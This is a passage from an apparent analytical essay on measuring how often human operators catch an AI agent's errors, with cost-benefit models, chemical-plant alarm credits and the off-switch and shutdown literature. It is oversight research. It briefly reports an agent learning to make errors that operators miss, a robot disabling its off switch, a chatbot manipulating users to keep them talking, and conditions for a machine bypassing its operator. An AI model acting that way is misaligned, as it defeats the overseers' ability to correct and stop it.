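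When rarity is the cause, q1 and q0 fall together as errors become less common, while d' changes little. One remedy is to show operators more errors than they would normally meet. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 290 users of an app for labelling medical images. The users looked for cancerous blood cells, which appeared in 20% of the images to be labelled. Practice images with feedback were mixed in, and either 20% or 50% of these showed a cancerous cell. When 20% of the practice images did, users missed roughly 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10 to 15% of the others. When 50% did, they missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

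*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these again increased false alarms. Some misses are slips of the hand by people used to pressing "no", so a button for undoing the last approval may be worth adding.

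Adding reviewers can increase the number of errors missed if they decide by majority. In an experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, individuals missed 51% of cancerous cells when 10% of the cells were cancerous, and a majority vote of seven people missed more. If three operators each caught 30% of wrong actions independently, a majority vote would catch 22% of them, while letting any one operator block an action would catch 66%.

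### Fatigue and wandering attention

People get worse at telling rare, unpredictable signals from everything else the longer they watch for them, according to research reviewed in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people whose targets appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

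That seems to conflict with the finding that rarity raises the criterion, but inattention and a higher criterion are hard to tell apart in summary figures. Suppose an operator with a q1 of 0.60 and a q0 of 0.05 starts approving a quarter of the actions without paying attention. The rates fall to 0.45 and 0.0375. The formulas then give a d' of 1.65 instead of 1.90 and a criterion of 0.95 instead of 0.70, so half of the change looks like reluctance to block, although the operator is no more reluctant than before.

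The timing of misses is more informative, because if fatigue is the cause, the catch rate should fall during a shift and recover after a break. Refusals fell over a session in Anthropic's test with planted commands, although part of that decline may reflect which testers kept going longest. The study in the running example ended after 50 actions, so it doesn't cover the part of the day when operators probably perform worst.

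A less reliable agent would not necessarily keep people alert. In *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, people's minds wandered regardless of how reliable the automation was. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. To find out how long a shift should be, the company could spread planted errors evenly over the day and compare the share caught each hour.

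### Trust that grows and breaks

Operators learn from experience how often a machine is right, and many check it less as their trust grows. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

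| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop was due to that good start. A comparison group that saw a wrong suggestion early would have helped.

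Trust can also build up over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

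Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than a reasoned increase in trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But the agents' code may have improved, which would leave less to criticise and justify a higher approval rate. The study did not measure code quality directly. Reviewers also differed, with 52% becoming more approving and 28% becoming less so.

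Visible mistakes can reduce an operator's trust in a machine. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people rated a model as less accurate after it failed at a task they considered easy than after it failed at a hard one. An agent that misspells a supplier's name may therefore lose more trust than one that misreads a complicated contract. Operators may be more careful only briefly after a visible failure, as seemed to happen in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

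As operators come to trust the agent, the log shows a slow rise in approvals that the agent's error rate does not explain. When a conspicuous failure breaks that trust, both q1 and q0 jump. To distinguish these changes in trust from real changes in the agent, the company has to audit approved actions. It should also measure again after each update, because operators will bring the trust they formed in the old version to the new one. Warnings can help somewhat, as *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found with non-experts in a simulated medical task.

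### Knowing about the test

A participant who expects errors looks harder for them, which may have happened in the second half of the coding experiment. The mammography study has the same problem, because the radiologists in the laboratory knew they were in an experiment, while those in the clinic did not know which cases were planted. Its gap of 18 percentage points therefore combines the effects of rarity and test awareness. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the gap, because they would expect radiologists to try harder for what seemed to be real patients. That is a reasonable argument about effort, but people in a test may also search differently because they assume there is something to find.

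A researcher can measure how operators' behavior changes when they know they are being tested by planting similar errors, at the same low rate, in an announced session and in ordinary work. If operators catch a larger share of the errors in the announced session, the catch rate from ordinary work is the one to use.

The company cannot keep planted errors completely secret from operators, and should not try to. The radiologists had all consented to the study, and the system told them that a case was planted when they tried to file an abnormal report on it. None of them reported recognising one before that. The company could likewise tell operators once that it will plant errors during the year, then wait a few weeks before it starts counting.

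### Workload and time pressure

A long queue leaves less time for each action, so operators may see less of the evidence, settle for a quick impression or respond too late. Caruso and colleagues compared search tasks with no time limit, limits of 8 to 12 seconds and limits below 6 seconds, and found no reliable difference in how far rarity shifted the criterion. This is weak reassurance, because tasks with short limits tend to have simpler images, and the result is about the effect of rarity, not the total number of misses. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes the combination of speed, accuracy and stress as underexplored.

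Waiting times at work are hard to interpret. In the study by Yu and colleagues, code reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in their early reviews and 13.5 hours in their later ones. Yu and colleagues think the code spent more time in a growing queue, and the reviewers probably did not spend longer reading it.

If workload lowers the catch rate, misses and late blocks should become more common as the queue grows. A company can check this by recording the queue length at each decision and planting errors at busy and quiet times. Randomly assigning some operators 20 actions an hour and others 60 is a better test, because difficult cases may also cause queues. If the catch rate drops above a certain load, the company can cap the queue or have the agent wait.

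### Small stakes and real accountability

Nobody loses money when a participant in an experiment approves a bad payment. Matzen and colleagues paid people $2 each, and in their first experiment 21 of 57 answered at random. They excluded these people and anyone else who was right less than 60% of the time. The exclusions make sense in a study of how people search, but a company cannot exclude its least attentive operators, so a catch rate calculated this way will be too high.

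*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of when people should rely on AI and found that 20 had recruited novices, who are the wrong people to study when estimating how likely operators are to override a machine.

Higher stakes probably make operators more careful, but they may not make up for the rarity of what operators are looking for. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, but how often a target appeared had a stronger influence than its reward. The radiologists also missed more cancers in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them. Accountability can lower the catch rate if an operator has to justify every delay but rarely hears about a miss.

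The reasons for intervening may also differ between settings. *Understanding Is Key* observed rail signallers who worked with automation in their normal jobs. Laboratory research had led the researchers to expect that signallers who thought the automation reliable and competent would intervene less. Instead, signallers who intervened more differed from those who intervened less mainly in how well they felt they understood the automation. A laboratory study that varies only the automation's reliability could therefore miss the factor that matters most in the control room.

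Comparing override rates in the experiment with those for errors planted in live work shows how large the gap is, but not which difference between the two settings causes it. Varying the payment within the experiment gives some idea of how much the stakes contribute.

### What the 0.60 could mean at work

The running example has so far assumed that operators behave the same way at work as in the study, which a company with only the study cannot know. The share of wrong actions is 20% in the study and 2% at work, so the company's estimate of 0.60 is probably too high, but there is no published estimate of how much. Caruso and colleagues compared conditions whose error shares differed by 25 to 48 percentage points, more than the 18-point difference here.

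The table gives some possibilities. In the second row, the criterion rises by 0.44, the same rise as between the laboratory and the clinic in the mammography study, calculated from the published error rates. The last two rows suppose, for planning purposes, that the catch rate halves, which no study has found for operators like these.

| Scenario at work (invented) | q1 | q0 | Wrong actions missed, of 200 | Override rate |
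|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the study | 0.60 | 0.050 | 80 | 6.1% |
| Criterion rises as in mammography | 0.43 | 0.018 | 115 | 2.7% |
| Catch rate halves, same sensitivity | 0.30 | 0.008 | 140 | 1.4% |
| Catch rate halves, same override rate | 0.30 | 0.056 | 140 | 6.1% |

An ordinary log can rule out some of these. If operators block 6.1% of actions at work, they have not become much more reluctant to block, so the two middle rows are wrong. The last row remains possible, because operators may block as much as before but be worse at choosing which actions to block. Only an audit or planted errors can distinguish it from the first row.

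Multiplying separate discounts for rarity, fatigue, trust and test awareness would count some effects twice. The mammography study changed several of these factors at once, so the gap it found already includes the effects of more than one.

### Is there a stable probability to measure?

A sceptic could take this variation as evidence that an operator has no single catch rate. Mitchell and colleagues provide much of the support for this view. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that the longer people supervise an AI agent, the more they lose the skills and awareness they need to correct it. If so, a catch rate measured in January would no longer be accurate for the same operator in June.

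Using a model built on the estimate can also change behaviour. Suppose the company trusts its estimate of 0.60 and sends operators only the actions that look risky. Operators now see a different mix of cases, and because they know the cases have been filtered, they may assume that the filter catches the worst. The catch rate changes as a result. The agent's behaviour can change too. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training on human feedback reinforces poor oversight, and an agent trained on operators' approvals could learn to make the kind of error that operators let through.

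Estimates that vary can still be useful, because most useful probabilities are conditional. The company needs to know how often its current operators, with this screen, agent and workload, will catch an error over the next few months. That figure can be good enough to choose between two screens or set staffing levels, provided the company states the conditions and measures again before they have changed much. Airports already do something similar with threat image projection.

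Individual misses also seem to be partly random. The experiments in *Errors in visual search* suggest that when a target is clearly visible, misses are almost entirely random. When targets are harder to see, more of the misses are predictable, and the same person misses the same target again. Where misses are predictable, a catch rate of 0.60 means that operators can see 60% of the errors and not the rest, so a second look by the same person would help little.

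The reply is weaker when the decision itself changes the conditions. An estimate made before the filter was introduced cannot justify relying on operators afterwards. The company would have to run the new arrangement on a small scale, plant errors in it and use the estimate from that trial.

There is little evidence on how quickly catch rates drift. Yu and colleagues measured the same reviewers over several months, but they measured approvals, not catches. The same is true of Goldsmith-Pinkham's study of radiologists. Evans and colleagues tested the same cancers twice, but the first test was in a clinic and the second in a laboratory. None of these studies measured the same operators' catch rate twice under the same conditions, so they offer no basis for choosing between monthly and yearly measurement. A company has to measure often at first, and less often if the results hold steady. It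 should also measure after any change to the agent, the screen or the staff.

How much the company can learn depends on the number of planted errors. With 100 in each round, and if decisions are independent, a fall from 0.60 to 0.30 would be clear, but a fall to 0.50 could easily be chance. To detect the smaller fall four times out of five, the company would need about 390 planted errors per round. Adding that many to 10,000 actions would raise the share of wrong actions from 2% to almost 6%, which could itself make operators more alert. The company would do better to spread the planted errors over several months and accept that it will notice a slow decline late.

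## Using the probabilities to decide whether oversight is worth its cost

Every review takes an operator's time, and some reviews delay work that was fine. Whether oversight is worth the time and delay depends on the catch rate, the needless-intervention rate, how often the machine is wrong, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The expected loss per action

Each cell of the two-by-two table of outcomes has a probability and a cost. Multiplying the two, adding up the cells and including the cost of the review itself gives

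expected loss per action = e(1 − q1)M + (1 − e)q0N + R

where e is the share of actions that are wrong, q1 the catch rate, q0 the needless-intervention rate, M the cost of a missed error, N the cost of a needless block, and R the cost of reviewing one action. In the running example, suppose that M is 100 euros, N is 2 euros and R is 0.50 euros.

| Item | Probability | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
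| Miss | 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.008 | 100 | 0.80 |
| Needless intervention | 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.049 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Catch | 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct acceptance | 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931 | 0 | 0 |
| Review | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | | | 1.40 |

Without review, the company loses eM, or 2.00 euros per action. The operators therefore save 0.60 euros per action, or about 6,000 euros per 10,000 actions. If the operator who blocks 6.1% of actions at random did the reviews, the company would lose 2.50 euros per action, because it would pay for the reviews and still miss almost every error.

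M is usually the hardest of these numbers to estimate, because it averages many cheap mistakes and a few very expensive ones. An expected loss also doesn't measure the worst case. If one wrong transfer could bankrupt a company, it needs a limit on transfers regardless of its expected loss.

### The break-even catch rate

Oversight breaks even when the loss with review equals the loss without it. Setting the formula equal to eM and solving for q1 gives

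break-even catch rate = [R + (1 − e)q0N] / (eM)

In the example this is 0.598 / 2, or about 0.30. The same equation can be solved for any other input while the rest stay fixed.

| Input | Value in the example | Review stops paying if it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, q1 | 0.60 | falls below 0.30 |
| Share of wrong actions, e | 2% | falls below 1% |
| Cost of a miss, M | 100 | falls below 50 |
| Cost of a review, R | 0.50 | rises above 1.10 |
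| Needless-intervention rate, q0 | 0.05 | rises above 0.36 |
| Cost of a needless block, N | 2 | rises above 14 |

The catch rate, the share of wrong actions and the cost of a miss matter equally, because the benefit of review is their product. A careful study of q1 is of limited use if the company has only guessed M to within a factor of three. The table shows that an update that halves the agent's error rate would leave the same operators barely worth their cost, even if they were no worse at catching errors. In the radiology experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the best assignment likewise left nearly all cases to the AI when a miss did little harm.

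Review can be worth its cost on average but not for part of the work. Suppose that one in ten correct actions is a payment, as in the study. Then 10,000 actions include 1,080 payments and 8,920 file actions, with 100 errors in each group.

| Per 10,000 actions (invented) | Loss without review | Loss with review | Break-even catch rate | Actual catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 10,000 | 2,736 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
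| File actions | 10,000 | 11,244 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| All | 20,000 | 13,980 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Reviewing file actions loses money because there are many more of them to read than payments, and their errors are rarer and harder to spot. If the company reviewed only payments, its loss would fall from 1.40 to 1.27 euros per action. This assumes that all errors cost the same. Reviewing file actions would save money if a wrong one cost more than about 131 euros. The company would have to test the new arrangement before adopting it, as with the filter for risky actions.

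All these figures leave out the cost of finding out what went wrong after an error is caught and doing the job properly. If this cost is K, the denominator of the break-even formula becomes e(M − K). With K at 50 euros, the break-even catch rate doubles to 0.60, and the measured operators only just cover their cost.

Some evidence suggests that errors by AI agents are hard to undo. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports an analysis of 95 failed runs by systems of several agents, in which a language model labelled where each error began. In 31% of the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the error. This figure does not estimate how often corrections fail, because the sample excludes runs that recovered. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy, which an agent restored to an earlier state would follow again. An operator who blocks a payment to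 a wrong account may therefore see the agent propose the same payment again.

### What a further study would be worth

The study of thirty operators put the catch rate between 0.49 and 0.71. The expected loss is 1.62 at the lower end and 1.18 at the upper end, both well below 2.00. If operators behaved at work as they did in the study, the company could introduce review without measuring anything more.

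Operators may catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the study, since errors at work are rarer and nobody is expecting a test. If the catch rate at work is half of what the study found, the interval becomes about 0.25 to 0.35, with the break-even rate in the middle. The result then also depends on q0. With a catch rate of 0.30, the loss is 1.92 if operators have become more reluctant to block and q0 has fallen to 0.008, but 2.01 if they block as often as before and are worse at choosing what to block. If only the criterion rises, by as much as it did in the mammography study, the loss is 1.68 and review is still clearly worthwhile.

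A further study has value only if its result could change the decision. Let S be the saving from review:

S = e × q1 × M − (1 − e)q0N − R

In the example, S is 2q1 − 0.598. A company that knew q1 exactly would review when S is positive and not otherwise, while a company that doesn't know has to decide on the average. The difference is the value of perfect information:

value of perfect information = E[max(S, 0)] − max(E[S], 0)

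where E stands for the expected value. If the catch rate at work is normally distributed around 0.30, with 95% of the probability between 0.25 and 0.35, this comes to about 0.02 euros per action, or 200 euros per 10,000 actions. That is surprisingly little for a decision that is wide open. Near the break-even point, however, the wrong choice costs almost nothing. At 0.25, review wastes 0.10 per action, and at 0.35 it saves 0.10.

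A real study provides imperfect information. A test with 100 planted errors would, on its own, give an interval of about 0.09 either side of the estimate, which is wider than the range the company started with. The test would be worth about 100 euros per 10,000 actions, roughly half the value of perfect information. The company would have to compare that with the cost of preparing the errors and having operators review them.

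Further study is worth much more if the company doubts whether the catch rate halves. Suppose it considers rates of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 equally likely. Review is worth its cost on average, so the company would introduce it without more evidence. If the true rate is 0.10, it would then lose 0.40 euros per action. Knowing the true rate would avoid this one-in-three chance of loss, so the information is worth about 0.13 euros per action, or 1,300 euros per 10,000 actions. A test with 100 planted errors could easily distinguish 0.10 from 0.30, so it would provide nearly all of this value. The total value grows with the number of actions the company expects before the agent or the screen changes again.

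### How ready operators should be to block

The costs also determine the best criterion. As in the radiology model, operators should block an action if the odds that it is wrong exceed N / M. If a miss costs 50 times as much as a needless block, the threshold is a probability of about 2%. Since 2% of all actions are wrong, operators should block every action that looks even slightly more suspicious than average.

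In signal detection terms, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − e)N / (eM)] / d'

which is ln(0.98) / 1.90, or −0.01. The table shows the expected loss at several criteria, with d' fixed at 1.90.

| Criterion c | q1 | q0 | Override rate | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 2% | 1.73 |
| 0.7 (measured) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 6% | 1.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 14% | 1.20 |
| −0.01 (best) | 0.83 | 0.17 | 19% | 1.18 |
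| −0.3 | 0.89 | 0.26 | 27% | 1.22 |

The measured operators are too reluctant to block actions. At work, they block an action only if the chance that it is wrong is at least 7%, as if a miss were 13 times as bad as a needless block, when it is actually 50 times as bad. Telling them the true ratio is therefore an easy first step, and could save up to 0.22 per action without any training in spotting errors.

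The company does not need to use the exact best criterion. At 0.2 the loss is only 0.02 higher, and operators block a quarter fewer actions. A criterion of 0.2 is probably the better target because the cost of a needless block may not stay at 2 euros. If staff who are used to 490 needless blocks per 10,000 actions have to sort out 1,700, delays will build up. If N were 4 euros, the best criterion would be 0.35.

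A better screen can reduce the loss as much as a lower criterion can. If a better screen raised d' from 1.90 to 2.40 and operators kept their criterion of 0.7, the loss would be 1.17, with fewer needless blocks than now. With both a better screen and a lower criterion, the loss would be 0.96.

The case for a better screen is stronger if errors differ widely in how obvious they are. With the s of 0.6 from baggage screening, operators can reduce the loss to 1.33 at best, at a catch rate of 0.71, so changing the criterion saves only 0.07. A company that doesn't know s should test the new instruction on a few operators, using planted errors, before it decides against redesigning the screen.

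### A person or an automatic check

Research on automation has long weighted error rates by their costs. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used this method to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion requires each candidate's probabilities of misses and false alarms, the costs of wrong decisions and the benefits of correct ones, and the prior probability of a failure. They note that it works much like signal detection and can also compare different kinds of automation.

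Suppose the company could replace its operators with an automatic check that catches 45% of wrong actions, blocks 3% of right ones and costs one cent per action. Misses and needless blocks would cost 1.16 per action with the check and 0.90 with the operators, so the operators make better decisions. But the check is cheaper once the cost of review is included, at 1.17 per action compared with 1.40 for the operators.

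The company could also have the check pass suspicious actions on to a person, but it should then reconsider the check's threshold. *Systems with Human Monitors* models an automatic monitor that alerts a human one, and shows that the best threshold for the automatic monitor alone is not the best for the two together. Designers usually choose the threshold for the automatic monitor alone.

### The standard credit for answering an alarm

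Chemical plants have long had to estimate how reliably operators intervene. Many use Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the yearly frequency of an event that could lead to an accident by each safeguard's probability of failure. An operator's response to an alarm usually counts as a safeguard that fails one time in ten. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives 0.1 as the typical probability that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. It considers 0.01 the best that a plant may be able to achieve, with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

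Frederickson (2002), in *The Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA) method*, reproduces an example from a draft of the international standard IEC 61511. A reactor loses its cooling water once in ten years, and the pressure could rupture a column and start a fire. Control of ignition sources, the automatic temperature control, the operator's response to the alarm and restricted access to the area each reduce the risk by a factor of ten, and a relief valve reduces it by a factor of 100:

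0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁷ per year

The team in the example gives the operator a failure probability of 0.1 because someone is always in the control room. The same draft lists 0.5 to 1.0 for people under stress, which would make the result five to ten times higher.

*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) traces the credit to a handbook on human reliability in nuclear power plants. The handbook has a curve showing how often control room staff fail to notice or correctly diagnose an abnormal event in the time they have. The curve assumes a single alarm, good working conditions, practice at least once a year and several operators in the room, which many chemical plants don't have. The usual rule is to allow a credit of 0.1 if operators have at least 20 minutes and can complete the whole response in the time available. Some companies accept ten or even five minutes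 if the whole response takes place in the control room.

Under the best conditions, Bridges and Clark would expect a failure probability of about 0.05, which analysts round up to 0.1. One badly controlled factor, such as fatigue or a confusing display, can multiply the error rate by 3 to 50. They therefore prefer regular drills, and reject the common view that a written procedure and a training programme are enough to justify using the 0.1 figure. For a plant with 20 operators and 130 alarm responses, testing every operator on every response once a year would take 2,600 ten-minute drills, or about 1% of the operators' working time. Testing a random sample would take much less.

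Three chemical companies tried such drills. A supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Bridges and Clark note that this does not test whether the operator would have noticed the alarm. The drills therefore measure only the later steps of an intervention, deciding and acting in time. By the calculation used for driver tests, 29 different operators would each have to complete a drill without failing to show, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of operators succeed.

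Practitioners also have doubts about the credit. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure the 90% success rate. Success requires that the alarm works, that nobody has suppressed it, and sometimes that two people both respond correctly. If each does so 90% of the time, independently of the other, the response succeeds only 81% of the time.

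HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance last updated in 2020, sets stricter requirements for alarms meant to reduce a risk by more than a factor of ten, but does not specify what reliability to assign to the operator. In slides from 2016, HSE asks for an analysis of the operator's task alongside any numerical estimate, and gives the operator no credit for reducing risk if the operator is not independent of the other safeguards. Bridges and Clark apply this rule strictly, so that if someone in a work group caused the problem, nobody in that group normally counts as a safeguard against it. By the same reasoning, an employee who gave an AI agent the wrong account number should not count as a check on the payment.

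The 0.1 is the wrong figure for the operators of an AI agent, because an alarm tells an operator that something is wrong, while the operators in the running example have to find errors themselves among thousands of ordinary actions. If the company assumed a catch rate of 0.90 when the real rate was 0.60, it would expect 20 missed errors per 10,000 actions instead of 80, and would estimate twice the real saving. The credit also has no counterpart for q0, because a needless shutdown does not add to the risk in a LOPA.

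### The off-switch game

A machine can make the same calculation to decide when it should let a person overrule it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a robot that tries to do what is best for a person without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can carry out an action directly, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The action has a value U for the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of zero.

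In the running example, compared with blocking everything, a right action that goes ahead is worth 2 euros and a wrong one costs 100.

| Agent's choice | Expected value per action |
|---|---|
| Act without asking | 0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 100 = −0.04 |
| Do nothing | 0 |
| Ask the operator | 0.98 × 0.95 × 2 − 0.02 × 0.40 × 100 = 1.06 |

The game leaves out the cost of the review. Subtracting it reduces the value of asking to 0.56, but asking is still the best choice. The table also includes switching the agent off, which was not part of the break-even calculation. At these costs, switching the agent off is slightly better for the company than running it unsupervised. Using switching off as the baseline raises the break-even catch rate from 0.30 to 0.32. This figure is rough because 2 euros is the cost of an occasional block, and stopping all the agent's work could cost far more per action.

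Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, asking is never worse than the other two choices. They compare this to the theorem that information never has a negative expected value, because the robot learns from the person's answer whether the action is good. If the answer is unrelated to the action's value, as it is when an operator blocks at random, asking is never better than the best alternative.

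Real people are somewhere in between. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure of what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. To study such cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

probability of letting the action go ahead = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

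where a larger β means a more erratic person. When the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution, asking becomes more attractive the less certain the robot is, and less attractive the more erratic the person.

This formula does not fit the operators in the example. They block 5% of right actions, worth 2 euros each, which corresponds to a β of 0.68. With that β, they would almost never let through an error that costs 100 euros, but they actually miss 40% of such errors. The formula assumes that people know what an action is worth, so it cannot account for errors that nobody notices.

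Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, remove this restriction by allowing any error rates, with separate ones for good and bad actions. In the symbols used here, their result is

value of asking = (1 − e)(1 − q0)N − e(1 − q1)M

The last term follows their proof, because the theorem itself has a misprint there. Acting without asking is better than asking if

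(1 − e)q0N > e × q1 × M

The machine should bypass the operator if needless blocks cause more loss than catches prevent. This is the break-even condition with R equal to zero.

In the game, the machine decides using its own estimates of these numbers. With the operators in the example, the inequality holds when e is below about 0.17%. An agent that estimated its error rate at 0.1% would therefore have no reason to ask, even if the true rate was 2%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly caution designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. They also note that their robot can learn about the person's wishes only from the off switch. If it had other sources of information, it might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

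Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what has to be true of the person and the machine for shutdown to protect people. Their example is a chatbot trained to keep users talking. It could manipulate a user into staying, or open a new window after the user has ended the conversation. They set three conditions:

- The human is vigilant, which means that they request a shutdown whenever, given what they can see, continuing is worse on average than stopping.
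- The system is obedient, so it always shuts down when asked.
- The system is cautious, so that shutting it down does no harm on average. This rules out a system that makes itself indispensable.

They prove that if all three hold, the expected value for the human is at least zero, where zero is a neutral level the modeller chooses. Unlike the proof for the off-switch game, theirs works for any pattern of human decisions that meets the condition. Their model also allows for a machine that ignores the request or cannot carry it out, which the off-switch game does not.

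Vigilance is less demanding than it sounds, because it depends on the information the person has. In the running example, a vigilant operator blocks every action with more than a 2% chance of being wrong. An operator who used the cost-optimal criterion would be vigilant but still miss 17% of the errors. An operator who blocked everything would also be vigilant, since Carey and Everitt allow unnecessary shutdowns. The measured operators are not vigilant, because they let through actions with a risk of up to 7%.

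The guarantee therefore does not show whether oversight is worth its cost, since an operator who blocks everything achieves a value of exactly zero before the cost of the reviews is subtracted. The proof also requires the human to be vigilant with probability 1, so it does not apply to an operator whose attention sometimes lapses. The measured operators fail this condition, but their review is still worth 0.56 per action in the example. Carey and Everitt name the need for constant supervision as a drawback and consider an alternative system that shuts itself down when it should.

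## Using the probabilities when control passes back and forth over time

The break-even calculation treats each of the agent's actions separately, so approving or blocking one has no effect on the next. But when a machine steers a car or works through a long task, earlier actions affect later ones, and an error can grow until someone stops it. The operator can step in at any moment and may later hand control back.

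The timing of a catch then matters as well as the catch rate. Suppose the agent in the running example starts copying records into the wrong folder, and each of the job's ten steps does 10 euros of damage. An error that nobody stops costs 100 euros, as before. If the operator stops 60% of such errors before the first step and never stops the rest, the expected loss is 40 euros. An operator with an 8.8% chance of stopping the error before each step also catches about 60% of them by the end, but the expected loss is about 62 euros because many catches come late.

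Taking over also requires effort, and an attempt may fail. Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib argue in *A Conceptual Framework for Shared Autonomy* that shared-autonomy systems depend on how and when the operator intervenes, and on the operator's state of engagement at the time. A model of these systems therefore has to track who has control at each moment.

### The Flip-Team model

Banik and Hovakimyan present such a model, called Flip-Team, in *Principled Authority Switching*. At each short time step, either the human or the machine has control. If the human has it, control passes to the machine only when both agree. If the machine has it, the human can try to take over. The attempt always succeeds if the machine is offering control at that moment. Otherwise it succeeds with probability p, which Banik and Hovakimyan call the "override propensity".

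Each step adds a penalty that depends on who has control and how far the system is from its target. A takeover adds a penalty h for the human, who has to switch attention, and an offer of control adds a penalty a for the machine. The shared goal is the lowest total penalty. The model calculates it by working backwards, choosing the option with the lowest penalty at the last step, then at the step before, and so on.

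Let Δ be the extra future cost of having the machine in control from the next step on, compared with the human. When the machine has control, there are three sensible options. Measured from the future cost under human control, they cost:

- leave the machine in control: Δ
- override, where the human tries to take over without an offer: (1 − p)Δ + h
- handoff, where the machine offers control and the human accepts: h + a

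The table uses the paper's values, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, with three invented values of Δ.

| Δ | Leave | Override, p = 0.7 | Override, p = 0.3 | Handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

When p is 0.7, the best option changes as Δ grows, from leaving the machine alone to overriding it, and then to a handoff. These are the model's three regimes. When p is 0.3, overriding is never the best option.

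The threshold between these two situations follows from two comparisons. Overriding is at least as good as leaving if Δ ≥ h/p, and at least as good as a handoff if Δ ≤ a/(1 − p). Both can hold only if

h/p ≤ a/(1 − p), which means p ≥ p* = h/(h + a)

With the paper's values, p* is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. In the full model, h and a grow with the square of the system's errors, such as a drone's errors in height and speed. The simple formula holds when each switching cost weights errors in every direction equally. Otherwise the threshold can change with the system's state, and the paper derives upper and lower limits for it.

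### What the threshold means

The threshold p* shows when an override can be better than both alternatives. Banik and Hovakimyan describe it as the lowest propensity at which human intervention is cost-effective, but this is too broad, because control can still pass to the human by a handoff when the propensity p is below p*.

A handoff also requires the machine to recognize when the human would do better, and an agent that has not noticed its own error will not offer control. The threshold therefore doesn't apply to errors that only the operator can notice, which are the errors for which oversight matters most. In these cases, an override only has to be better than leaving the machine in control, so it is worth trying whenever Δ ≥ h/p, however small p is. With p at 0.3, Δ must be at least 1.0.

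The paper recommends alerting the operator or reducing switching costs if p is below the threshold p*, and suggests that an operator who is consistently above it may be intervening too much. But p* depends only on the two switching costs, so it would be the same for a machine that is almost always right and one that is often wrong. It therefore cannot show whether someone intervenes too much. Raising the machine's switching cost a from 0.2 to 0.6 would lower p* from 0.60 to 0.33, and an operator with a p of 0.4 would then be above the threshold, although nothing had improved.

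The proof also never compares a handoff with leaving the machine in control. A handoff costs h + a, or 0.5, so it is the better choice once Δ exceeds 0.5. But when p is 0.3, the published rule leaves the machine in control until Δ reaches h/p, or 1.0. At a Δ of 0.8, following the rule would cost 0.80, while a handoff would cost 0.50.

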